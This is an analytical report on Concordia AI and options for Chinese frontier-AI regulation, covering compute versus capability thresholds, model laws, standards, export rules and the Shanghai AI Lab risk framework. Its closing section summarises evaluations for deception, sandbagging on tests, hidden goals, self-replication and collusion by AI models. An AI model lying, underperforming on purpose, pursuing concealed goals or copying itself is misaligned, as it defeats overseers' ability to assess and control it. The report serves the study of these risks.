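# Concordia AI on How China Could Regulate Frontier AI

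## Concordia AI, its reports on China, and the two kinds of trigger

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It advises on safety policy inside China, helps build up technical safety research there and promotes cooperation with other countries. Foreign readers know it mostly for its English-language reports and newsletter. These cover how Chinese officials, companies and scientists deal with the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

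Any law on frontier models needs a trigger, which is a condition that determines which models are covered. Once a model meets it, the developer has legal or voluntary duties. The trigger can be a compute threshold, which is a fixed amount of computing used in training, or a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do in tests. China's existing rules for filing AI services with the government use neither.

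### The organisation

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving to AI safety, and is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng leads Concordia AI's international work. According to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, this work has included United Nations processes, the global AI safety summits and unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, and Ng was also a writer for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

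Concordia AI's funding is only partly public. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write that Concordia AI is independent and takes no money from any government or political group. They also disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which they say were for work unrelated to the report, but they don't name the companies or give amounts. Concordia AI also holds a post in the system it describes, as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee.

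None of this proves bias, but judging Chinese companies or regulators harshly could hurt Concordia AI, which matters when reading its upbeat reports. There are also few alternatives to consulting income. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an essay by Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The essay argues that Chinese philanthropy offers independent safety researchers almost nothing and that commercial safety providers depend on paying customers.

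Concordia AI writes the reports for outsiders and presents them in person. Tse handed the 2023 edition to other participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. In October 2026 a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) cites Politico for this visit, as well as for meetings at technology companies in New York and Washington and an appearance at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Some of the discussion was about coordinating an international slowdown in the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down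 if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The best-known compute threshold is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

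The EU's compute threshold is flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model below it, based on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The EU's real target is therefore capability, and compute is an easy first estimate of it.

The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety test results. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal threshold.

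State laws still use the number. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. State laws on frontier safety have begun to resemble one another, as Axios' *AI+ Government* observed when OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill, SB 315.

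Compute is useful as a trigger because people can estimate it before training starts and measure it before release. A developer knows how many chips it has booked and for how long, and an auditor can check the answer against bills and logs. A capability threshold can't be applied until someone has built and tested the model, and even then others may object that the test missed what the model could do with better prompting or tools.

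Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch. A small model trained narrowly on biology may be more dangerous than a huge one that writes marketing copy. A model can also become more capable after training, through longer reasoning or software that lets it act as an agent, with no increase in its training compute.

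An older Chinese model shows how this can go. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text, about two for running the model forward and four for working out how to adjust it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens in training:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

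DeepSeek's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to the leading closed models of the day. A Chinese law that copied the EU threshold would therefore have missed the model that made DeepSeek famous. With the same design, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

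The word "active" matters here too. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Put the total into the formula by mistake and the answer comes out near 6 × 10^25, well over the EU line. A compute threshold needs a counting rule as well as a number. (The calculation is an illustration and not an argument that Concordia AI makes.)

### The *State of AI Safety in China* reports

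Concordia AI's credibility on these questions rests largely on its survey reports. The first, about 160 pages long, came out in October 2023, when the organisation was still called Concordia Consulting. A forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reproduces its executive summary. The report surveyed six fields: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert opinion, self-governance by AI labs and public opinion.

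The main finding on regulation was that China had built powerful regulatory tools but was not using them on frontier risks. It had a registry of algorithms and safety reviews for certain AI functions, and both could later cover those risks. At least thirteen notable labs had published preprints on AI safety in the previous year, but Chinese safety tests did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and the labs had done little to govern themselves. There was too little evidence on public opinion to conclude much.

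For the May 2024 edition, which has a more explicit method, Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept only those about frontier models (mainly large models and AI for science) and sorted them by research direction. They found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month in the previous seven. The most popular topic was alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match what people want, while few papers covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

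To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. It counted a group if at least one member held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified. The 2023 list had thirteen, but it used a much looser standard, so the lower number isn't evidence of a decline. Eight of the eleven had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a top conference, or who ranked among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and lagging.

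Zhou and colleagues were less impressed by the companies. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had all described safety measures for new models, but none had reported tests for the more extreme risks. DeepSeek's technical paper for its V2 model discussed no safety benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues could not verify Ant Group's claim that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics.

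Another edition followed in July 2025. Concordia AI published the latest, with an interactive companion website, on July 14, 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In that edition, it counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

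The counts rise from 6 a month in 2023 to 57 in a single month of 2026, roughly a ninefold increase. The early figures are averages over several months, while the later ones are for single months, which can be unusually high or low. The counts also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown. If research of every kind grew at a similar rate, that share has stayed the same. Still, a measurement quirk is unlikely to explain a ninefold rise, and it seems safe to say that many more Chinese researchers now work on these problems.

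The 2024 edition contains one proposal for a capability threshold. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists called for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability. The signatories included Zhipu AI's chief executive and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Concordia AI only reports this proposal. Its own suggestions for working with China, in the same edition, cover shared safety standards and evaluations, research funding and spreading the benefits of AI, but include neither kind of threshold.

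### Layers of policy, and what a developer has to file

Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as layers that run from hard to soft. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter listed five in a review of 2024: national guidance from the top leadership, national regulations and policies, ethics rules for science and technology, voluntary standards, and action by local governments.

Guidance from the top leadership sets a general direction but doesn't specify what developers must do. In July 2024 the third plenum, a major meeting of the Communist Party leadership, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Official study materials co-edited by President Xi grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters as a matter of public safety and national security. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, called this one of the strongest public signals so far that the top leadership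 is concerned.

The next level is binding regulations, which are organized by type of service. Ng lists three sets, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is mostly in charge of them. Regulators have kept adding rules for particular services, such as the ban covered in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The ethics system requires reviews during research and development for certain uses of AI. The most important voluntary standards come from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards. At the lowest level, six provincial-level governments had issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence by October 2024, mostly to promote the technology. Ng follows these policies because Beijing often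 tries a policy locally before adopting it nationally.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. For the assessment, providers largely follow a TC260 document that focuses on whether the training data and the model's output are legal. Zhou and colleagues counted at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deep synthesis algorithms that companies had registered by March 2024.

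These measures apply when a company offers a model to the public. Even a modest public chatbot has to file, but a company could train a model past 10^26 FLOP, use it only in its own laboratories and have no obligations to the regulator under them. This makes sense if the concern is political speech, since a model that nobody talks to cannot sway anybody. It leaves a large gap if the concern is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, because a developer may be running its most capable model for months before the public sees it.

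Ng thinks regulators could build on the filing system. Developers already have to submit a self-assessment, so if officials became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to test for that as well. This is plausible and would be quick, since it needs no new agency. But it would not change which developers have to test. Regulators would need a new trigger to catch a powerful model before release, and Ng does not propose one in the talk.

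### Is the Chinese state serious?

Much of the case for optimism about China depends on treating paper counts and policy documents as signs of official commitment. The introduction to Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast with Tse and Ng, *The State of AI Safety in China*, presents the optimistic view that safety governance is much further along in China than people abroad realize, and that international coordination is therefore quite possible.

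Paper counts are weak evidence for this because they measure what researchers choose to study, and most of the groups are in universities. State funding would be better evidence, and the 2024 report gives some figures. China's national science foundation had opened its first call for projects on value alignment, worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in total, and two of its six research directions were on safety. A larger call of 20 million yuan had one safety direction out of eleven. A government that considered frontier risk urgent could spend far more. These figures are from 2024, though, and may not reflect current spending.

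Policy mentions are somewhat better, because in China a phrase in a leadership document can prompt ministries to act, but they are also easy to make. Concordia AI is fairly candid about this. In 2024 it found that top leaders were promoting both development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and it noted that regulators had softened the generative AI rules after industry complained about the first draft. A later newsletter, *AI Safety in China #24*, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon.

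China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and questions what the Chinese state means by "safety". It argues that the Party's political goals remain central to how the state thinks about AI, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". As Concordia AI points out, the Chinese term, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, so a count of documents that mention it can include many about censorship and data protection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) is sceptical about motive. It judged that Beijing backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority remained innovation and growth.

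The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests without publishing them. The 857 releases also presumably include many small models and variants that no sensible threshold would cover, so the share among frontier models could be quite different. Even so, nine is very few for a country whose safety research has grown this much, and that growth has not made disclosure routine.

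Sceptics could also point to Beijing's public statements in autumn 2026. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) recounts that when American AI leaders renewed their calls to slow frontier development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, suggests that one reason is that many in China find AI doomsday warnings remote and Western. An official there might expect to deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible.

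The best reply is that rejecting a slowdown is different from rejecting safety. At the same September summit, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and the White House said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. China's top leaders are also paying more attention to AI. *AI Safety in China #20* reported that the Politburo, the Party's leading body, had held its first meeting dedicated to AI since 2018. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from the summer and autumn of 2026 mention Xi's first appearance at the country's main AI conference, a warning from the AI regulator about loss of control, and a new safety department at ByteDance.

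The filing system also imposes compliance costs that companies in most other countries do not face, according to Zhou and colleagues. Sceptics and optimists mostly agree that a state that made hundreds of developers register their products and test them for political content can clearly compel developers to act. They disagree about whether Beijing will ever use this power to address the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. Counting papers and citing speeches cannot settle that disagreement, but a binding duty would do much to settle it. By Ng's account in October 2024, a senior official of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, had suggested a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally before passing a national AI law.

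## What it says about Chinese draft laws and standards

China has no national AI law, but its legal scholars have been drafting versions of one since 2023. Three groups have published model laws, which are unofficial suggestions to the legislature. Such drafts only sometimes influence the official text. In his introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments published at Stanford University, Graham Webster recalls that scholars drafted a privacy law for China in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort stalled for years, and little of their text survived in the law that took effect in 2021.

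### The 2023 model law and its negative list

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released the first model law in August 2023, a few months after the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work on an AI law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, led the team. Concordia AI led the English translation.

The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI that would require a government permit to develop or release. This is much stronger than the filing system, because officials could refuse a permit before anyone had trained the model. But the draft doesn't specify what goes on the list.

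In the DigiChina collection, Jason Zhou, a senior research manager at Concordia AI, called the draft "hazy" on which AI capabilities count as high-risk. The draft didn't make clear how regulators would draw up the list, or how the list would fit with the ethics reviews that China already required for some research. Zhou expected regulators to find the list's exact contents hard to settle, and said that striking the right balance between innovation and safety would depend on them. Zhou otherwise described the draft's approach as flexible and pragmatic.

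Article 43 would also require developers of foundation models to get a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body made up mostly of outsiders. The draft doesn't define a foundation model, so Jason Zhou used the usual meaning, a model that is trained on large amounts of data and can be used for many purposes. The article sets no minimum level of compute or capability, so it would cover a modest open-weight model as well as the most powerful one in the country. Articles 25 and 50 require human control of AI, including when it operates autonomously. Zhou took these provisions as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risks.

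Regulators could write either kind of threshold into a negative list. They could list models above 10^25 FLOP, or models that can help a novice make a pathogen. A permit that comes before development favours compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. (This follows from the design of the draft. Jason Zhou's published criticism is about capabilities.)

China has since introduced a weaker form of review before development. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final rules on AI ethics reviews, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second round of review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final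 rules dropped. The developer's own committee or an outside service centre does the first review, whereas the government would have done it under the negative list.

### The later model laws

Scholars associated with the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published the second model law in March 2024. It has a category of "critical AI", and its effect on frontier models depends largely on whether a model enters that category through its compute, number of parameters or number of users, and on the threshold. Concordia AI's newsletters from 2026 mention the CUPL draft but don't discuss these criteria. They focus more on how both groups have come to write about extreme risks.

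In spring 2026 the CASS group published an outline of ten changes for version 4.0 of its model law. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the fourth change concerns the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. Developers would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. The sixth change extends these duties to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The duties have become more specific since 2023 and now explicitly cover loss of control, the danger that most concerns frontier safety researchers. The trigger for these duties has hardly changed, at least in the outline, which still refers to foundation models in general.

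The CUPL scholars published a list of research topics at about the same time, and state media shared it widely. They argue that as AI becomes more capable, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They want the law to provide for frontier safety standards, early warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI noticed that some of the people who wrote the CASS draft had joined the CUPL discussions as guest experts, and suggested that the two efforts might be converging. It also judged that a national AI law, if one comes, is now more likely to cover extreme risks.

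The third group, at Nanjing University, released an "AI Basic Law 1.0" in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with around 30 for each of the others, because the group wants a short law of principles that leaves the detail to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for four parallel laws, with this one alongside three others covering risk, innovation and the public sector separately.

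Most of the triggers in the Nanjing draft depend on use. Article 25 bans uses such as terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 treats an activity as high-risk if it affects life, safety or major property, or if it takes place in a sensitive field such as healthcare, finance or the courts. One clause refers to capabilities, covering AI that can do things like "large-scale dissemination", "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion" in ways that may cause systemic risk. These are mostly abilities to influence the public, which is also the filing system's focus. A model that excels at designing toxins would be covered only by the clause on life and safety, and only once somebody engaged in an activity that affected them. The draft gives developers, providers, deployers and users different obligations, but the developer of an unreleased frontier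 model could fairly argue that few of them applied yet.

Concordia AI described the Nanjing draft as much less comprehensive than the EU's AI Act and as a different model for a Chinese AI law. It did not say which of the three models it preferred. In October 2026 Concordia AI was again covering expert draft laws, which suggests that scholars were still working on them.

The clearest capability trigger proposed by Chinese legal scholars applies only to open-weight models. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want China to set up a permanent centre to assess the risks of these models. They sort models into three tiers by capability and how far they can spread. The top tier is for highly capable models that would pose serious threats if malicious actors acquired them. Liao and Zhang don't think open models urgently need regulation now, but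 they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. Concordia AI called the proposal "notably concrete", but it doesn't include a test with a pass mark, which a developer would need most.

### Zhou Hui's safety valve, and the odds of a law

In a journal essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui, who led the 2023 draft, also proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. In support, the essay cites leading AI scientists who warn that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Zhou Hui wants strict criteria for using this power, to prevent abuse, but Concordia AI's summary doesn't list any.

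The suspension power would be in addition to a comprehensive law covering AI from design to retirement. Zhou Hui considers the current rules fragmented and poorly coordinated, with unclear authority, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

If a company is training a dangerous model in private, the State Council can't use its power to suspend unless someone tells it about the model. So that power seems to need a reporting duty that begins during development, and the duty needs a trigger. Compute would be the obvious one, for the same reason as with the negative list. Neither Zhou Hui nor Concordia AI draws this conclusion in the newsletter's account.

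An expert group made a similar proposal at the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. It called for international emergency protocols that could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Concordia AI thought this could shape the regulator's views, but noted that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. China also has a standard on responding to AI emergencies. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, it sets out procedures and institutional roles but mentions frontier risks only briefly.

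Concordia AI has been consistently cautious about the likelihood of an official AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer, and Concordia AI reads them as a sign that a comprehensive law is under consideration but not urgent. Zhou Hui concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on the need for one. In April 2026, while the scholars were publishing their drafts, two articles in state media argued that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Concordia AI saw strong momentum among the scholars but would not predict whether or when a law would appear.

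That caution looks right, because three years of drafting have produced three competing models while official signals have weakened. If China adopts a trigger for frontier models in the next few years, it will more likely do so through a regulation or a standard, which ministries can issue without waiting for the legislature.

### What the standards grade

TC260, the national standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, setting out risks, principles and general countermeasures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source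 models and loss of control. Version 3.0 was out by late September 2026, when Concordia AI presented it as a clue to Chinese thinking before President Xi met President Trump.

TC260 writes the detailed standards that carry out the frameworks. Its priorities for 2026, as listed in *AI Safety in China #26*, begin with classifying and grading AI *applications*, and also include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and the safety of services that imitate people. A separate 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, including one for classifying agent applications. These documents suggest that TC260 mainly thinks of grading AI by its use. None of the 2026 priorities mentions training compute. Grading by application makes sense for a hospital chatbot or a trading agent, but not for a model that a company is still testing internally, because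 it has no application to grade.

This could change under WG9, the AI Safety Working Group that TC260 announced in March 2026. A group for emerging technologies previously handled this work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Concordia AI took the new group as evidence that TC260 was giving safety a higher priority, and advised readers to watch for a revised plan of the standards it intends to write.

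Concordia AI then joined WG9, so it now comments on a group it belongs to. The group's chair runs the laboratory that co-wrote Concordia AI's risk framework. These ties are reasons to read its praise for the group with some care. Membership also gives Concordia AI a more direct way to influence Chinese thresholds than publishing a newsletter does.

Someone would also have to run the tests for a capability threshold. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is a candidate. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any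 changes. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its tests.

These ratings are close to what a capability threshold requires, but Concordia AI does not report any duty that follows from a "high" rating. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. Its testing plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI said it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results.

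### A compute threshold in the export rules

China's first official numbers for frontier models came from the trade authorities. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026) lists 23 of them under AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

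Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives the tests. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of computing, presumably in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability at a world-leading level, defined as a place in the top ten

Chinese ministries have drafted a compute threshold equal to the one California and New York use, but it would trigger quite different requirements. A Chinese developer above the threshold would need permission to export its technology, though it would not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

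The second condition will often apply long before the first. Take an imaginary model of the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with 2 trillion parameters in total, 50 billion of them active, trained on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb its training compute is:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 are the three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it meets the third condition because it ranks in the top ten.

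DIGITIMES put this third condition in the headline of its 2026 article, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a ranking keeps up with better algorithms by itself. But a developer can't know before release where its model will rank, and its rank depends on what rivals do. An unchanged model could drop out of the top ten in a month. The result also depends on who does the ranking, and on whether five versions of one American model take up five places. Rong's article doesn't settle either point.

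A ranking is reasonable for export policy, because a government that wants to protect its technological lead cares about relative position. It would be a poor trigger for safety duties. If the best twenty models could all help someone build a biological weapon, a top-ten rule would leave out half of them. The rule would also impose duties on ten developers even if none of the models had that ability.

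The draft also sets true capability thresholds for agents. An agent's planning technology can qualify by splitting a task into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of the steps. Other thresholds concern coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 outside tools. These thresholds are unusually exact, but the planning test is less demanding than it looks. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, failures are independent and the agent can't recover from them, it will finish a 20-step chain only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

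The ministries' motives are mixed. In answers to reporters, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) cited keeping AI under human control and stopping dangerous technology from spreading, and gave AI that writes malicious code as an example. Rong sees a policy of "technological sovereignty" and connects it with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. Beijing blocked the purchase in April 2026. The scope of the rules fits Rong's explanation at least as well as the ministry's. Foreigners can still use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers, but running it on servers abroad counts as an export. A safety regulator might defend that distinction too, since a developer can cut off a misbehaving customer only while it runs the model itself.

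Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its October 29 newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Some readers abroad had feared that China was about to stop releasing open-weight models. The ministry's explanation supports Concordia AI's reading, since the rules exclude technology that is already public and a company that wants to open-source something new can get an automatic licence. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by October 22.

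Registration gives the government a record of who is sending frontier technology abroad. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its price. Officials could add a question about safety tests, much as Ng has suggested for the filing system, and the export thresholds would then trigger a safety duty. That duty would not cover a model that never left the country. The idea of adding this question is an inference from the rules, not a proposal by Concordia AI.

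In the recommendations of its 2024 report, issues #24 and #26 of its newsletter, and its spring 2026 coverage of the Nanjing draft, Concordia AI does not directly say whether China should adopt a compute threshold for safety. This isn't evidence that it opposes one, since the newsletters mostly report other people's ideas, and the proposals they describe contain no compute figure to endorse or criticise. The closest thing to a view is Jason Zhou's 2023 complaint that a law with a permit system should make clear which capabilities count as dangerous.

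## The risk framework written with Shanghai AI Lab

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It explains which capabilities count as dangerous much more fully than Concordia AI had before. The framework sets voluntary capability thresholds. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, and the results determine which safeguards it needs and whether they should release it.

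Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the conference, calls the framework a "guideline" for developers. Outsiders sometimes overstate its force. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says Shanghai AI Lab "requires" tests for extreme risks before release, but the lab has no power to require anything of other companies.

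The framework now has several related documents, and Concordia AI did not write all of them. The developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, co-wrote the latest one.

| Date | Document | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | Technical report applying it to 18 models | Shanghai AI Lab, with help from Concordia AI staff |
| February 2026 | Technical report, version 1.5 | Shanghai AI Lab |
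| July 2026 | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
| November 2026 | Companion framework for open-weight models | Concordia AI and Z.AI |

### From a threat to a decision

A developer starts by identifying risks. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts them into four categories by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and existing institutions.

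The developer then needs thresholds. A red line is a level of risk that nobody should cross, and a yellow line is an early warning below it. In the 2025 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab treats red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. Each scenario combines three elements:

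- the deployment environment, meaning where and how the model runs, who uses it and who oversees it
- the threat source, which could be a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own misaligned goals
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen

Suppose the outcome to prevent is an attack that cuts off a city's electricity (this example is not from the framework). The environment might be an AI agent with internet access and tools for running code. The threat source might be a criminal gang with no expert hackers, and the enabling capability would be finding an unknown flaw in the grid's software and writing code to exploit it. Testers pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that decide whether the attack works. If the gang can already do everything except write the exploit, testers would focus on whether the AI can write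 it.

The test results put the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is manageable. The developer can deploy the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

In version 2.0, the safeguards for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. Risk committees and review boards inside the company supervise the process. Unlike China's filing rules, the red-zone rules can stop a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

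The idea behind the framework is the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab presented in 2024. It says that safety and capability should improve in proportion, following a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. An official from China's main economic planning agency praised the idea at the 2025 conference. The principle is hard to object to, but it doesn't work as a measurement yet because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, and changing the scale of either axis changes the angle.

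### The 2025 test results

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models available by July 10, 2025, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen of them were open-weight. The lab found that no model crossed a red line in the areas where it assigned zones.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
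| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests; spotting errors in biology lab protocols | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
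| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight reasoning model, shows how the system works for cyber offence. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, and a task in which it had to go from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit on its own. DeepSeek-R1 tied for the best score in the group on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, at 98.2%, but it stayed below the yellow line for cyber offence. Based on that risk alone, DeepSeek could release it normally and keep monitoring it for problems.

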